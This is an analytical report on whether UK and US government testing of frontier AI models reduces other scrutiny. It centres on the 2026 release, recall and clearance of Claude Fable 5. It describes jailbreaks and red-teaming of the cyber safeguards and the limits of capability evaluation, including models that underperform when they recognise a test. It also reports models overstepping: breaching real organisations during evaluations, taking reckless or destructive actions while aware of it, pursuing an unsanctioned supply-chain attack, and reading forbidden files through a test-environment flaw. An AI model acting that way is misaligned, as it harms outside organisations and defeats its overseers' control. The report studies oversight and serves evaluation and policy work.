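# Does government testing of frontier AI models lower other scrutiny of their release?

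## What government testers do, and how a test could lower other scrutiny

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The British and American governments each run an institute that tests some of these models before their public release, a practice called pre-deployment testing. The British institute is the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind voluntarily give the institutes access to their models.

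The tests are meant to find dangers before the public encounters them, but people who hear that a government institute examined a model may think it safer than the examination justifies. The developer's own staff, outside researchers, regulators, judges and ordinary users may also scrutinize the release less than they otherwise would, because an official body has already examined the model. There are only a few years of evidence from AI on whether this happens, but there are decades of evidence from drug approval, bank supervision and workplace inspection.

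### The testers and their terms

Both institutes date from 2023. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, AISI is the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful AI models. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget.

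CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed "safety" from the name in June 2025, he complained of regulations "used under the guise of national security", MeriTalk reports. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes the centre's core function as largely the same before and after the name change.

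On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Together with two older agreements, which it had already renegotiated, these brought the number of large US developers taking part to five. CAISI is part of NIST, the US standards institute, which published the announcement. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. In the autumn of 2026 the centre was renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "CAISI" below refers to the centre under both names.

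Because access is voluntary, a developer or its home government can withhold it, so a tester has reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests. In September 2026 AISI did not get access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep their newest models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had meanwhile told a parliamentary committee that AISI still had early access to other leading models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. Asked how long that would last, he told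 Bloomberg, NDTV Profit's source, that one must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Neither institute has a general power to certify models, that is, to state formally that a model meets a given standard. AISI says that its tests do not certify a model as safe. Tom's Hardware noted in May 2026 that CAISI also lacked permanent legal standing, because Congress had not passed any of the bills that would have written it into law.

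The range of dangers is also limited. The centre's page on NIST's site, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, commits it to "demonstrable risks" and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. These are mostly dangers of misuse, in which a person gets a model to help with an attack. The examples do not include loss of control, in which a model acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it.

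To test a model for misuse, evaluators usually start by working out how someone could do harm with it. They design proxy tasks that are harmless enough to run in a laboratory but close enough to the real thing to be informative, such as finding a planted software vulnerability or answering troubleshooting questions about a laboratory procedure. Then they try to get the model to do those tasks. If it can, someone is supposed to hold back the release or strengthen the safeguards, which are the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. The simplest safeguard is a filter on requests.

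According to NIST, developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testing these versions makes sense if the aim is to learn what a model can do at all, but it doesn't show whether the safeguards on the public version hold. Someone who hears only that "the government tested it" can't tell whether the testers examined the model's capabilities or its public safeguards.

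### Four statements that are easy to confuse

News of a pre-deployment test can carry any of four messages:

- The government saw the model.
- The government tested the model for some dangers.
- The testers found no serious problem.
- The model is safe.

Each claims more than the one above it, and nothing in the testing arrangements guarantees the step from one to the next.

Official announcements often support only the weaker claims. The May 2026 agreements gave CAISI access, which shows only what the government may look at. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that in October Narayan named Google's Gemini 4 Argon as one of the models under evaluation but did not list the others. Those evaluations were still in progress, so they had no results yet.

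A release after a test also doesn't imply that the test went well. A developer can receive an adverse finding, meaning a result that reflects badly on the model or its developer, and release the model anyway. Leicht observed in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written when OpenAI's o1 was a recent model, that no jurisdiction then required a new model to achieve particular evaluation results before release. He added that evaluators hardly ever recommended for or against a release. They handed over their results, and the release process continued. Under those conditions, an outsider can infer very little about what the testers found from the fact that a model was released after testing.

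The widest gap is between "no serious problem found" and "safe". Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a test can only set a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that performs a dangerous task has that capability, but a model that fails may have it too, because the evaluators may not have found the right way to draw it out.

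Their best example comes from cybersecurity. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo first exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error in software. Another project, Naptime, then put the same model in a better scaffold, the surrounding program that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps. Without retraining, the model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. A tester who stopped at the first figure would have underestimated the model's hacking ability.

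Barnett and Thiergart think the problem is manageable in principle for misuse, provided that evaluators are better than attackers at getting the model to do dangerous work. Access to versions without safeguards gives evaluators one such advantage. They are much more pessimistic about loss of control, because a model that recognised a test might underperform on purpose, and good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how a model would behave in situations the testers didn't think of. Their paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long been pessimistic about AI risk, and its claim that current methods cannot overcome these limits is open to doubt. The Naptime result is enough to support the more modest point that failing to find a capability does not show that the model lacks it.

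### What a clean result is worth

How much a clean result should reassure anyone depends on how many dangerous flaws the test would have caught. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 frontier models have a dangerous flaw. The test catches 30% of such flaws and never raises a false alarm. Of the 20 flawed models it catches 6 and misses 14. That leaves 94 models with a clean result, and 14 of those 94 have the flaw. So a clean result lowers the chance of a dangerous flaw from 20% to about 15%. Writing *p* for the chance before the test and *c* for the share of flaws that the test catches, the general rule is:

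chance of a flaw after a clean result = *p*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *pc*)

If a reader believes that the test catches 95% of flaws, the same formula gives about a 1% chance that the model is dangerous. The reader has reasoned correctly from a wrong belief about the test, and now thinks the model is roughly twelve times less likely to be dangerous than the evidence supports. The test result justifies lowering the estimate from 20% to 15%. The further drop to 1% is unearned reputation, the gap between how safe people think a tested model is and how safe the test gives them reason to think it is.

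If people know that a test took place but not its result, the chance stays at 20%, because the tested models are the same 100 as before, including both the 6 that the test caught and the 94 that it didn't.

If outsiders know that a developer would never release a model after an adverse finding, they can infer from a release that there was no such finding, and the chance that the released model has a flaw is 15%. If the developer repairs every flaw that the testers find and then releases all 100 models, 14 of them still have a flaw, so the figure is 14%. If the developer releases regardless, the figure is again 20%. How much outsiders can learn from "tested before release" therefore depends on what the developer does after an adverse finding, and under voluntary arrangements they mostly cannot see that.

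Readers cannot see the catch rate either. According to Barnett and Thiergart, even the testers do not know it, because there is no principled way to tell whether an evaluation has drawn out everything a model can do. Readers therefore have to guess, and they will trust the model too much if they guess too high and too little if they guess too low. Someone who dismisses government testing as just for show and keeps their estimate at 20% after a clean result is also making a mistake, though a smaller one in this example.

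Unearned reputation concerns belief. The related term legitimation means the acceptance a release gains from having gone through an official examination, whatever the examination found. A minister who thinks the test worthless may still find a release easier to defend because it was tested.

### The argument that testing misleads, and the reply

People in the AI safety field have made versions of this argument for several years, mostly about evaluations in general, with government institutes as one case among several. On the internet forums where many of them write, the usual word is "safety-washing", by analogy with greenwashing. It means misleading people into thinking that a product is safe, or that its maker puts safety first. Other forum users pointed out early that this charge is harder to prove than greenwashing. Measuring a firm's carbon emissions can show that its green label is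 false, but there is no agreed measure of AI safety. An accusation of safety-washing can therefore amount to no more than a complaint that a company works on a different problem from the one the accuser cares about.

In a 2024 paper, *Reasons to Doubt the Impact of AI Risk Evaluations*, Gabriel Mukobi examined whether evaluations achieve much. *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a narrower concern that evaluations, like forecasts of AI risk, will present guesses as credible-sounding numbers, which could lead a reader to settle on 95% when the true figure is 30%.

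Leicht, who supports evaluations as a policy tool, thinks people learn not to react when tests repeatedly have no consequences. If a model is released despite worrying results and nothing visible happens, opponents of regulation can say at the next debate that the evaluators were worried last time as well. He also notes that developers benefit from alarming results, because a finding that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises its abilities. If he is right, even an adverse finding can help a release, and testing would legitimize the release regardless of what the testers found.

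By 2026 some forum critics had gone further and wanted testing stopped altogether. They argued that it shifts the burden of proof away from developers, who should have to show that a dangerous technology is safe before they proceed. Under a testing regime, developers can proceed until someone else shows that a particular model is dangerous. The critics also said that evaluators depend on the companies for access and so end up helping with their publicity. Defenders replied that lawmakers find it far easier to make an existing test compulsory than to invent one, and that American drug regulation also grew in stages before the law of 1962 made manufacturers prove their case. Neither side has good evidence on whether governments would have imposed something stricter, or nothing at all, without voluntary testing.

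The opposing view is that outside tests push developers to do better. NIST credits CAISI's agreements with "driving voluntary product improvements". This is plausible, because testers find faults that the developer missed, and a developer who expects a capable outsider to attack its model has a reason to attack it first. But NIST's announcement names no product that changed, and an agency's praise for its own programme is weak evidence. By August 2026 OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to the Associated Press, but it could have done so because it valued either good tests or the endorsement.

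Both views can be true of the same test. In the illustration, testing cuts the share of dangerous models from 20% to 14% if every detected flaw is repaired, but a trusting public may believe the share is 1%. Whether the world ends up safer then depends on how much others reduce their own scrutiny.

### Five routes by which scrutiny could fall

**Public belief** is the most direct way a test could lower other scrutiny. If it has this effect, people who learn only that a government tested a model will rate it safer, although that fact alone gives them no reason to. They will also treat a clean result from a narrow test much like one from a thorough test. Polls show no general complacency in the United States. *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, which Wiblin wrote after the November 2026 elections, cites polls in which four in five Americans want the government to keep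 AI safety rules even if that slows development, and 67% think AI is advancing too quickly, against 2% who think it is advancing too slowly. By then CAISI and its predecessor had had testing agreements for more than two years. But the polls asked about AI in general. A person can fear the technology and still worry less about a model that officials have tested, so only a comparison of public views on tested and untested models would show whether testing has this effect.

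The second way a test could lower other scrutiny is by reducing **developer diligence**, the effort a developer puts into finding and fixing dangers before release. Economists use the term moral hazard for taking less care because someone else checks the work or bears part of the loss. One would expect developers who count on a government test to shorten their own tests, move staff elsewhere, or hand over models with faults they could have found themselves. The drop in diligence need not be large to matter. In the illustration with repairs, the test lets 70% of flaws through, so if less careful work raised the share of flawed models arriving at the institute from 20% to about 29%, the public would be no safer than with careful developers and no test.

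The limited evidence on AI developers suggests the opposite. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes in-house testing at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as growing in late 2026, alongside calls for more outside scrutiny. But models also became more capable over that period and their failures more public, and either change would have increased internal testing even without a government institute.

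Government tests could also reduce **access for independent researchers** by crowding it out. Developers have little time before a release and few engineers who can support an outside team. A developer that has satisfied the government may see less reason to let in a university group or a non-profit. If this were happening, outsiders would get shorter or more restricted access to models that a government had tested, and developers would cite the official test as their excuse. Independent evaluation could also displace government testing. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promoted independent evaluation firms, whose access the companies can limit or end. In the Associated Press's report, Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn asked what role that leaves for government testing.

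**Reliance by other regulators** has the most official encouragement. Tom's Hardware reports that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructs regulators to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI systems. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in March 2026 CAISI also began working on evaluation methods with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government. An agency with no AI specialists would benefit from using CAISI's results. The problem arises when an agency treats a test for chemical weapons and hacking as an answer to its own question, which might be about medical advice or credit decisions. Agencies would then cite the test where they used to demand their own evidence, and would open fewer inquiries into tested models than into comparable untested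 ones.

The last route is **legal exposure**. Someone who sues a developer for negligence has to show that it failed to take reasonable care, and the developer can offer government testing before release as evidence that it did take care. A legislature could go further and give developers of tested models a formal defence. If testing lowers scrutiny this way, defendants will cite the test in court, some courts will dismiss claims or reduce damages because of it, and insurers will charge less to cover tested models. Early dismissals would also reduce scrutiny beyond the individual case, because a lawsuit that proceeds can force a company to disclose its internal records.

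## Claude Fable 5 in June 2026: tested, released, withdrawn and cleared

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, after testing that, by its account, involved the British and American governments. Three days later the US government forced the model off the market, and at the end of the month the commerce secretary announced that his office had approved it. Throughout those weeks Anthropic used the official testing to defend the model in public, at first against the US government and later alongside it.

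### Testing before the launch

In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model it had "made safe for general use". Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. Anthropic thought it too dangerous to sell openly, and gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software against attack.

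Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the two models, includes results from AISI's capability tests, which give an idea of what those safeguards hold back. In a simulated company network, an early version of Mythos 5 carried out a complete attack in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI judged that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access to them.

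Fable 5's main defence against would-be hackers is two automated checks. The first screens all traffic by monitoring the model's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to the second, a separate AI model that decides whether to block it. On most interfaces, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers blocked requests instead. Anthropic tuned the checks to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be some distance from anything dangerous.

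Testers check such a defence by attacking it, which the industry calls red-teaming. A technique that gets past the safeguards is a jailbreak. Most jailbreaks open up only one kind of request. A universal jailbreak opens up nearly everything the safeguards are supposed to block, and Anthropic worried about this kind most.

AISI received the final launch version of the cyber safeguards and reported its findings in its own words in the card. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about hacking. After about two more days of work, they extended it to longer tasks, in which the model uses tools over several steps, and sometimes got it to complete several malicious steps in a row. They could not yet get it to complete a whole long attack reliably, and were still working on that when Anthropic released the model. AISI called these interim results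 from a compressed testing window. It also warned that the time its testers had needed was "not a measure of the relative robustness" of the safeguards, because they had been adapting their methods to a new setting.

Private testers had less success. Gray Swan, a security firm, ran a public contest with Anthropic that drew about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours of work. Contestants found two jailbreaks, each of which worked for a single task, but no universal one. However, they were attacking Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, and a smaller private contest on Fable 5 itself drew only 2,000 submissions, none successful. Anthropic conceded that contestants could not automate their attacks through its API or go back a step after a block. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, got Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser, but needed five days to adapt its method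 to the launch version.

Anthropic has said that the US government also took part in the red-teaming, but the card's account of attacks on the cyber safeguards does not mention this. One favourable result in that account comes from an external partner that Anthropic does not name. Readers of the card in June could therefore see what AISI had found, including the unfavourable part, but not what American officials had tried or whether any of it had worked.

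### Recall and return

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. Export controls normally restrict which foreigners may receive a technology, but this directive barred every foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, the administration had never before ordered an AI company to restrict access to one of its models.

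The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) plays down the finding, concluding that the method had reached only routine defensive work, which the safeguards blocked out of caution. When the company gave the same work to other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and a rival's Kimi K2.7.

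That account comes from an interested party, but it has some outside support from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. Willison (2026) quotes an article in *The Atlantic* in which she describes reading the White House's report on the jailbreak. She thought it showed the model working as its makers intended. Anthropic had given her the report and chosen her to appraise it, though she said Anthropic wasn't paying her.

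Anthropic changed the safeguards anyway. It worked with the government to train a new check that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

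Whether Anthropic or the government was right about the Amazon report, the episode casts doubt on the idea that an official test shows outsiders how safe a model is. If Anthropic was right, Fable 5 was nearly as safe on 9 June as on 1 July, and the official approval gave customers almost no new information about its dangers. If the government was right, the model reached the public with a fault serious enough to justify a recall, despite weeks of red-teaming, some of it by the government itself.

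### How Anthropic and the government used the testing

Anthropic first publicly cited the tests against the government within hours of the directive. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the safeguards were red-teamed for "thousands of hours in total", and lists the US government first among the testers, followed by AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams. It says these tests showed the safeguards were "substantially more effective than those of any previously deployed model".

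Some of the testing supports that. Anthropic's automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7. The unnamed partner also ranked Fable 5's safeguards above those of every other model it had tested. But in a card that Anthropic had published three days earlier, AISI wrote that its results were not comparable with its tests of other models' safeguards. Anthropic listed all the testers together and drew one conclusion from the list, which gave the comparison the backing of a government institute that had expressly declined to make it. The statement also correctly reported that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, but it left out AISI's progress towards one, which the launch announcement had included.

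Anthropic responded similarly to a private critic, a hacker who claimed soon after the launch to have jailbroken Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company rejected the claim and stressed the extensive red-teaming behind the release. Past testing is a weak reply to a new jailbreak, since a working method is one the testers missed, but it is a better reply to the charge that a company released a model carelessly.

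By 30 June the two sides had stopped arguing. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that his office had "worked closely with Anthropic to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

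The CAISI sentence is strange given the dates, because it also covers the old safeguards, which were in place when the government took the model off the market. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose concerns Anthropic had spent two weeks trying to satisfy. If CAISI's researchers already thought the safeguards extraordinarily strong on 12 June, their opinion did not prevail. They may equally have formed that opinion during the negotiations, or said something more qualified that Anthropic summarised generously, and outsiders cannot tell which.

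Lutnick did not mention a standard that the model had met or a danger that the tests had ruled out, though his sentence is easy to read as a verdict on safety. In the fuller version in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he gives the purpose as ensuring "alignment across the US Government" and strengthening American leadership in AI. By "alignment" he presumably meant agreement between government departments, rather than the usual AI safety meaning, that a model behaves as its makers intend.

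The terms of the directive also don't support a broad reading of the clearance. The directive concerned foreign nationals, so Anthropic could lawfully have kept selling Fable 5 to Americans for the whole 18 days if it had been able to check its users' nationality. Lifting it meant that the government no longer objected to foreigners using the model, which is different from finding the model safe for anyone. Axios also reported that it was still unclear which technical or policy changes had met the department's concerns, particularly about foreign access.

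Press coverage simplified this. *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review* (Ticong, 2026) specified the kind of review in its headline, but *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* (Jacobs) did not. Jacobs' subheading attributed to Anthropic the claim that its new safeguards blocked nearly all known exploits, although Anthropic's figure covered only the one technique in the Amazon report. CyberScoop gave the block rate as 99.9%, while Anthropic's announcement said "over 99%". Both errors made the model look safer than Anthropic had claimed. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration, which fits the known facts better than a clean bill of health.

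Two headlines and two errors are too few to show how the press as a whole covered the return, and they are not evidence of what readers believed. Psychologists have run experiments on how people interpret official approval of other products, but nobody seems to have run one on this announcement.

### What CAISI itself published

CAISI appears to have published nothing about Fable 5. Anthropic's one sentence seems to be the only public account of what its researchers concluded, and it omits how long they tested, which tasks they used, and whether they got past the safeguards. AISI's short passage in the system card covers all three points at least in part.

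Officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reports, which may explain its silence. Gizmodo relays that the centre was still expected to evaluate models internally. A footnote in Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) dates the *Wall Street Journal*'s story about the White House reining in CAISI to 9 June, the day Anthropic launched Fable 5. So CAISI could not easily have corrected Anthropic's summary even if its researchers had found it too generous.

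The centre still published some work. AISI's list of publications includes a joint assessment with CAISI, from July, of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which the two institutes found to be behind the leading closed American models. The list, whose latest posts date from 26 October, has no post about Fable 5's safeguards, and AISI's findings on them are public only because Anthropic published them.

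This arrangement leaves the developer to report the results of tests on its own model. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed AISI's partial jailbreak at launch. But a developer can choose when to quote a tester and how much of the result to repeat, and Anthropic's account of the testing became noticeably more favourable between 9 and 12 June. Readers never had CAISI's own findings to compare with Anthropic's account.

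### The danger that the safeguard tests left out

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, so the public learned of its part in the breaches within a month of the approval.

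The June tests of the safeguards could hardly have given warning of this, because they dealt only with misuse. They measured how much skill and time a person needs to get forbidden help from the model. In an evaluation of hacking ability, the tester asks the model to attack a practice target and intends no harm to anyone else. The danger is that a badly built test environment lets the model reach real systems, and the model goes on to attack them.

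Mythos 5 also runs without the cyber safeguards that CAISI and AISI were trying to bypass in Fable 5, so those safeguards would not have restrained Mythos 5 even if nobody had bypassed them.

A good result for the safeguards is mildly reassuring about accidents with Fable 5. The safeguards monitor what the model does as well as what the user asks for, so they could interrupt a Fable 5 agent that began hacking on its own initiative. In one benchmark where the model had to build attacks on the software inside the Chrome browser, they flagged 407 of 410 runs. They took 27 turns on average to do so, which might be too late if the model were already inside somebody's network.

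Anthropic had examined this kind of danger separately in the same system card. It reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that analysis of the model's internal workings indicated it was aware of overstepping at the time. AISI contributed its own tests to that part of the card. Anthropic nevertheless rated the overall risk from misaligned behaviour as low. On 25 June, while the model was still off the market, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary to "very low" to match the wording later in the document. The correction reflected no new result, but it made the most prominent statement of this risk more reassuring about a month before the disclosure.

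Someone who read the card closely in June could have been less surprised on 30 July than someone who had read only that the government approved the model, which doesn't specify what the approval covered. The testing that Anthropic cited on 30 June concerned cyber misuse, and a later Anthropic post confirms that the safeguards are specific. Anthropic's cyber checks aim to block activities such as writing malware or breaking into systems. They are not meant to stop other misuse, such as fraud that involves no hacking, although other checks may.

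AISI met the same danger in its own work, disclosing in an incident report that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. On 23 October it followed up with an analysis of why Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, one that reaches its victims through software they rely on. This incident was separate from those Anthropic disclosed in July. A government institute that had tested the model before release was still learning, months later, how it behaved.

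### Whether anyone watched less closely

The recall counts against the view that official testing lowers scrutiny. The government had helped to test Fable 5 and still acted against it within three days. Anthropic says that by then it had received the government's evidence only verbally. Anthropic cited thousands of hours of red-teaming, but this did not get the order withdrawn. If anything, the officials gave the earlier testing too little weight.

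This case is a poor basis for generalising because relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. The two had quarrelled over military uses of AI, and Jacobs recalls that President Trump had called Anthropic a "radical-left, woke company". The same test record might have protected a company that the White House liked better. The case shows that testing does not guarantee protection, but it does not show how much protection testing usually provides.

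The fault that led to the recall became known through Amazon, whose researchers evidently did not treat government testing as a reason not to test the safeguards themselves. But Amazon is an unusual outsider. Jacobs reports that it had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and might invest another $20 billion. It also sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud business and belongs to Project Glasswing. It had the staff to attack the safeguards and a large financial interest in whether they worked. A hospital or a small software firm has neither, and would be much more likely to trust an official test.

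I found no sign in this case that the prospect of government testing made Anthropic careless. Moral hazard predicts that a developer would put less effort into safeguards, but Anthropic says that in the month before launch it moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on its safeguards. This is the company's own account, and a commercial motive would explain the increase just as well, since Anthropic could not sell a model this capable to the public until the safeguards were good enough.

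After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform where security researchers report flaws, and invited them to submit jailbreaks of the model. It promised government testers earlier access to models and safeguards, along with staff and computing power to help with the tests. The staff and computing power would make the testers more dependent on the company they test, but the measures as described add scrutiny overall.

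The invitation came with a draft scale, from 0 to 4, for grading reported jailbreaks, which Anthropic is developing with its Glasswing partners. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools offer gets the lowest grade, "informational", regardless of the other criteria. Judging by Anthropic's account, the Amazon report would probably have received this grade. That may well be the right grade, but it would put a finding that kept the model off the market for 18 days at the bottom of the developer's own scale. However many outside reports there are, how much they achieve will depend partly on who sets the scale.

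There is no good evidence on whether the press, customers and independent researchers looked less closely at Fable 5 after 1 July. Nobody seems to have compared the number of jailbreak reports, the depth of customers' security reviews or the tone of news coverage before and after the approval. Fable 5 would be a poor subject for that comparison, because it had been on sale for only three days before the recall, and the recall drew far more attention to it than an ordinary release gets. A better study would follow several models of similar ability, some with official approval and some without. Such a group would be hard to assemble, especially since the government had also asked OpenAI in late June to limit GPT-5.6 to approved customers.

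There are scattered signs that scrutiny continued. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, examined how far outsiders could verify the system card and compared it with four earlier ones from Anthropic and others from OpenAI and Google. Benchmarking firms also tested Fable 5, but its safeguards interfered. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8 answered in Fable 5's place on roughly 8% of its tasks, and independent testers could not evaluate Mythos 5 at all because Anthropic had not released it to the public. Those limits came from Anthropic's own precautions and would have existed without any government test.

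The evidence from the successor model, Mythos 5.1, is mixed. Anthropic reported in its system card that an outside partner had seen the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach, so outside testers were still finding faults and the company was still publishing them. However, AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. Ticong, in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, points out that AISI had been allowed to test Mythos 5 even while the US government was restricting that model to selected American organisations, and that nobody had explained the difference. The White House later asked AISI to wait until American officials had finished their own tests, which suggests that the US government's preferences may have mattered more than any belief that an approved line of models needed less checking.

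## The UK AI Security Institute: what it says its tests show, and what it publishes

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* is AISI's fullest explanation of why its tests do not certify a model as safe. AISI published the blog post before changing its name in February 2025. The institute thought the science was "too nascent" for independent tests to certify a system, by which it meant giving confident assurance that the system is safe. One difficulty was finding the limit of what a model can do. AISI's staff reworded prompts, gave models extra training and tools, and broke through safeguards, but the institute said it still had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a determined attacker would.

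AISI tested anyway because an outsider with no stake in a launch can check what a developer claims about its own model, and may find weaknesses while there is still time to fix them. Testing also gives the government early warning of what models can do, and a state tester can use national security knowledge that private firms don't have.

AISI also expected independent checks to support "public confidence". This is in tension with its refusal to certify models, because most people will hear only that AISI tested them.

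The post also describes how AISI hoped to organise its tests in three tiers. Light automated tests take one to two weeks, including checks and the write-up. They are broad, but AISI rates their accuracy as low. If the results are worrying, staff spend another week or two devising attacks and drawing out the model's abilities by hand. The deepest tier can take several weeks and may include trials that compare people working with and without the model's help. The first tier is the weak point, because if a light test misses a problem, nobody runs the deeper tests. AISI said it was an open scientific question how far the light tests can substitute for the others.

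AISI's testing depends on what developers give it. It wanted versions of models that don't refuse any requests, the ability to switch safeguards off, and regular talks with the developer's engineers. Outsiders often couldn't tell whether it got them. When Anthropic released the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it reported that AISI had tested a "near-final model" and shared the results with its American counterpart. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concluded that AISI had probably received only the shallowest access, since Anthropic would have mentioned deeper access. The post inferred this from Anthropic's silence, but Anthropic's wording gave readers little other evidence.

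### The joint reports of late 2024

In the autumn of 2024, AISI and the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October and OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December.

Near the start of the Sonnet report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warn that their results "should not be interpreted as an indication of whether" any system they evaluated "is safe or appropriate for release". They repeat the warning almost word for word in the o1 report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). In both reports they call the findings preliminary and the assessment partial, and add that comparisons between models are not endorsements.

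The Sonnet tests covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. Most of the results compare the model with others already on the market. Sonnet solved 32.5% of the US institute's 40 public hacking challenges, and the best other model solved 35%. AISI used 47 challenges, most of them private. Sonnet solved 36% of the ones at "cybersecurity apprentice" level, and the best other model solved 29%. On multiple-choice questions about laboratory research, Sonnet mostly did much worse than human experts, but with software tools it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences.

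The safeguard results were bad. The US and UK institutes' *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that the American testers got past the model's safeguards in most cases using publicly available jailbreaks. AISI added private jailbreaks and found that it could "routinely" get past them too. Anthropic received these findings before the release and then released the model. The release may have been reasonable, since the institutes noted that other models had the same weakness and that developers have further defences against misuse. But the fact that two governments had tested the model did not mean that its safeguards had held.

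At least one outside group used the results. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* cited the biology and safeguard findings as evidence of "significant shortcomings" and of the need for the US institute's work. So an official test gave critics material they would otherwise have had to produce themselves.

The o1 tests did not cover safeguards. The institutes tested an early version of o1 that lacked some of the public version's protections and had trouble using tools, and they made no claims about any other version. They found it largely comparable to existing models, but somewhat better at cryptography challenges. Their two publications give different figures for AISI's apprentice-level challenges. In the technical report, o1 and the best comparison model both solve 46%. In the summary, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, o1 solves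 36% and the best comparison model 46%.

AISI did not publish its biology findings for either model. It gave no reason in the reports, though details of how a model helps with dangerous biology are an obvious thing to withhold. The public therefore has only the American results on one of the gravest dangers tested.

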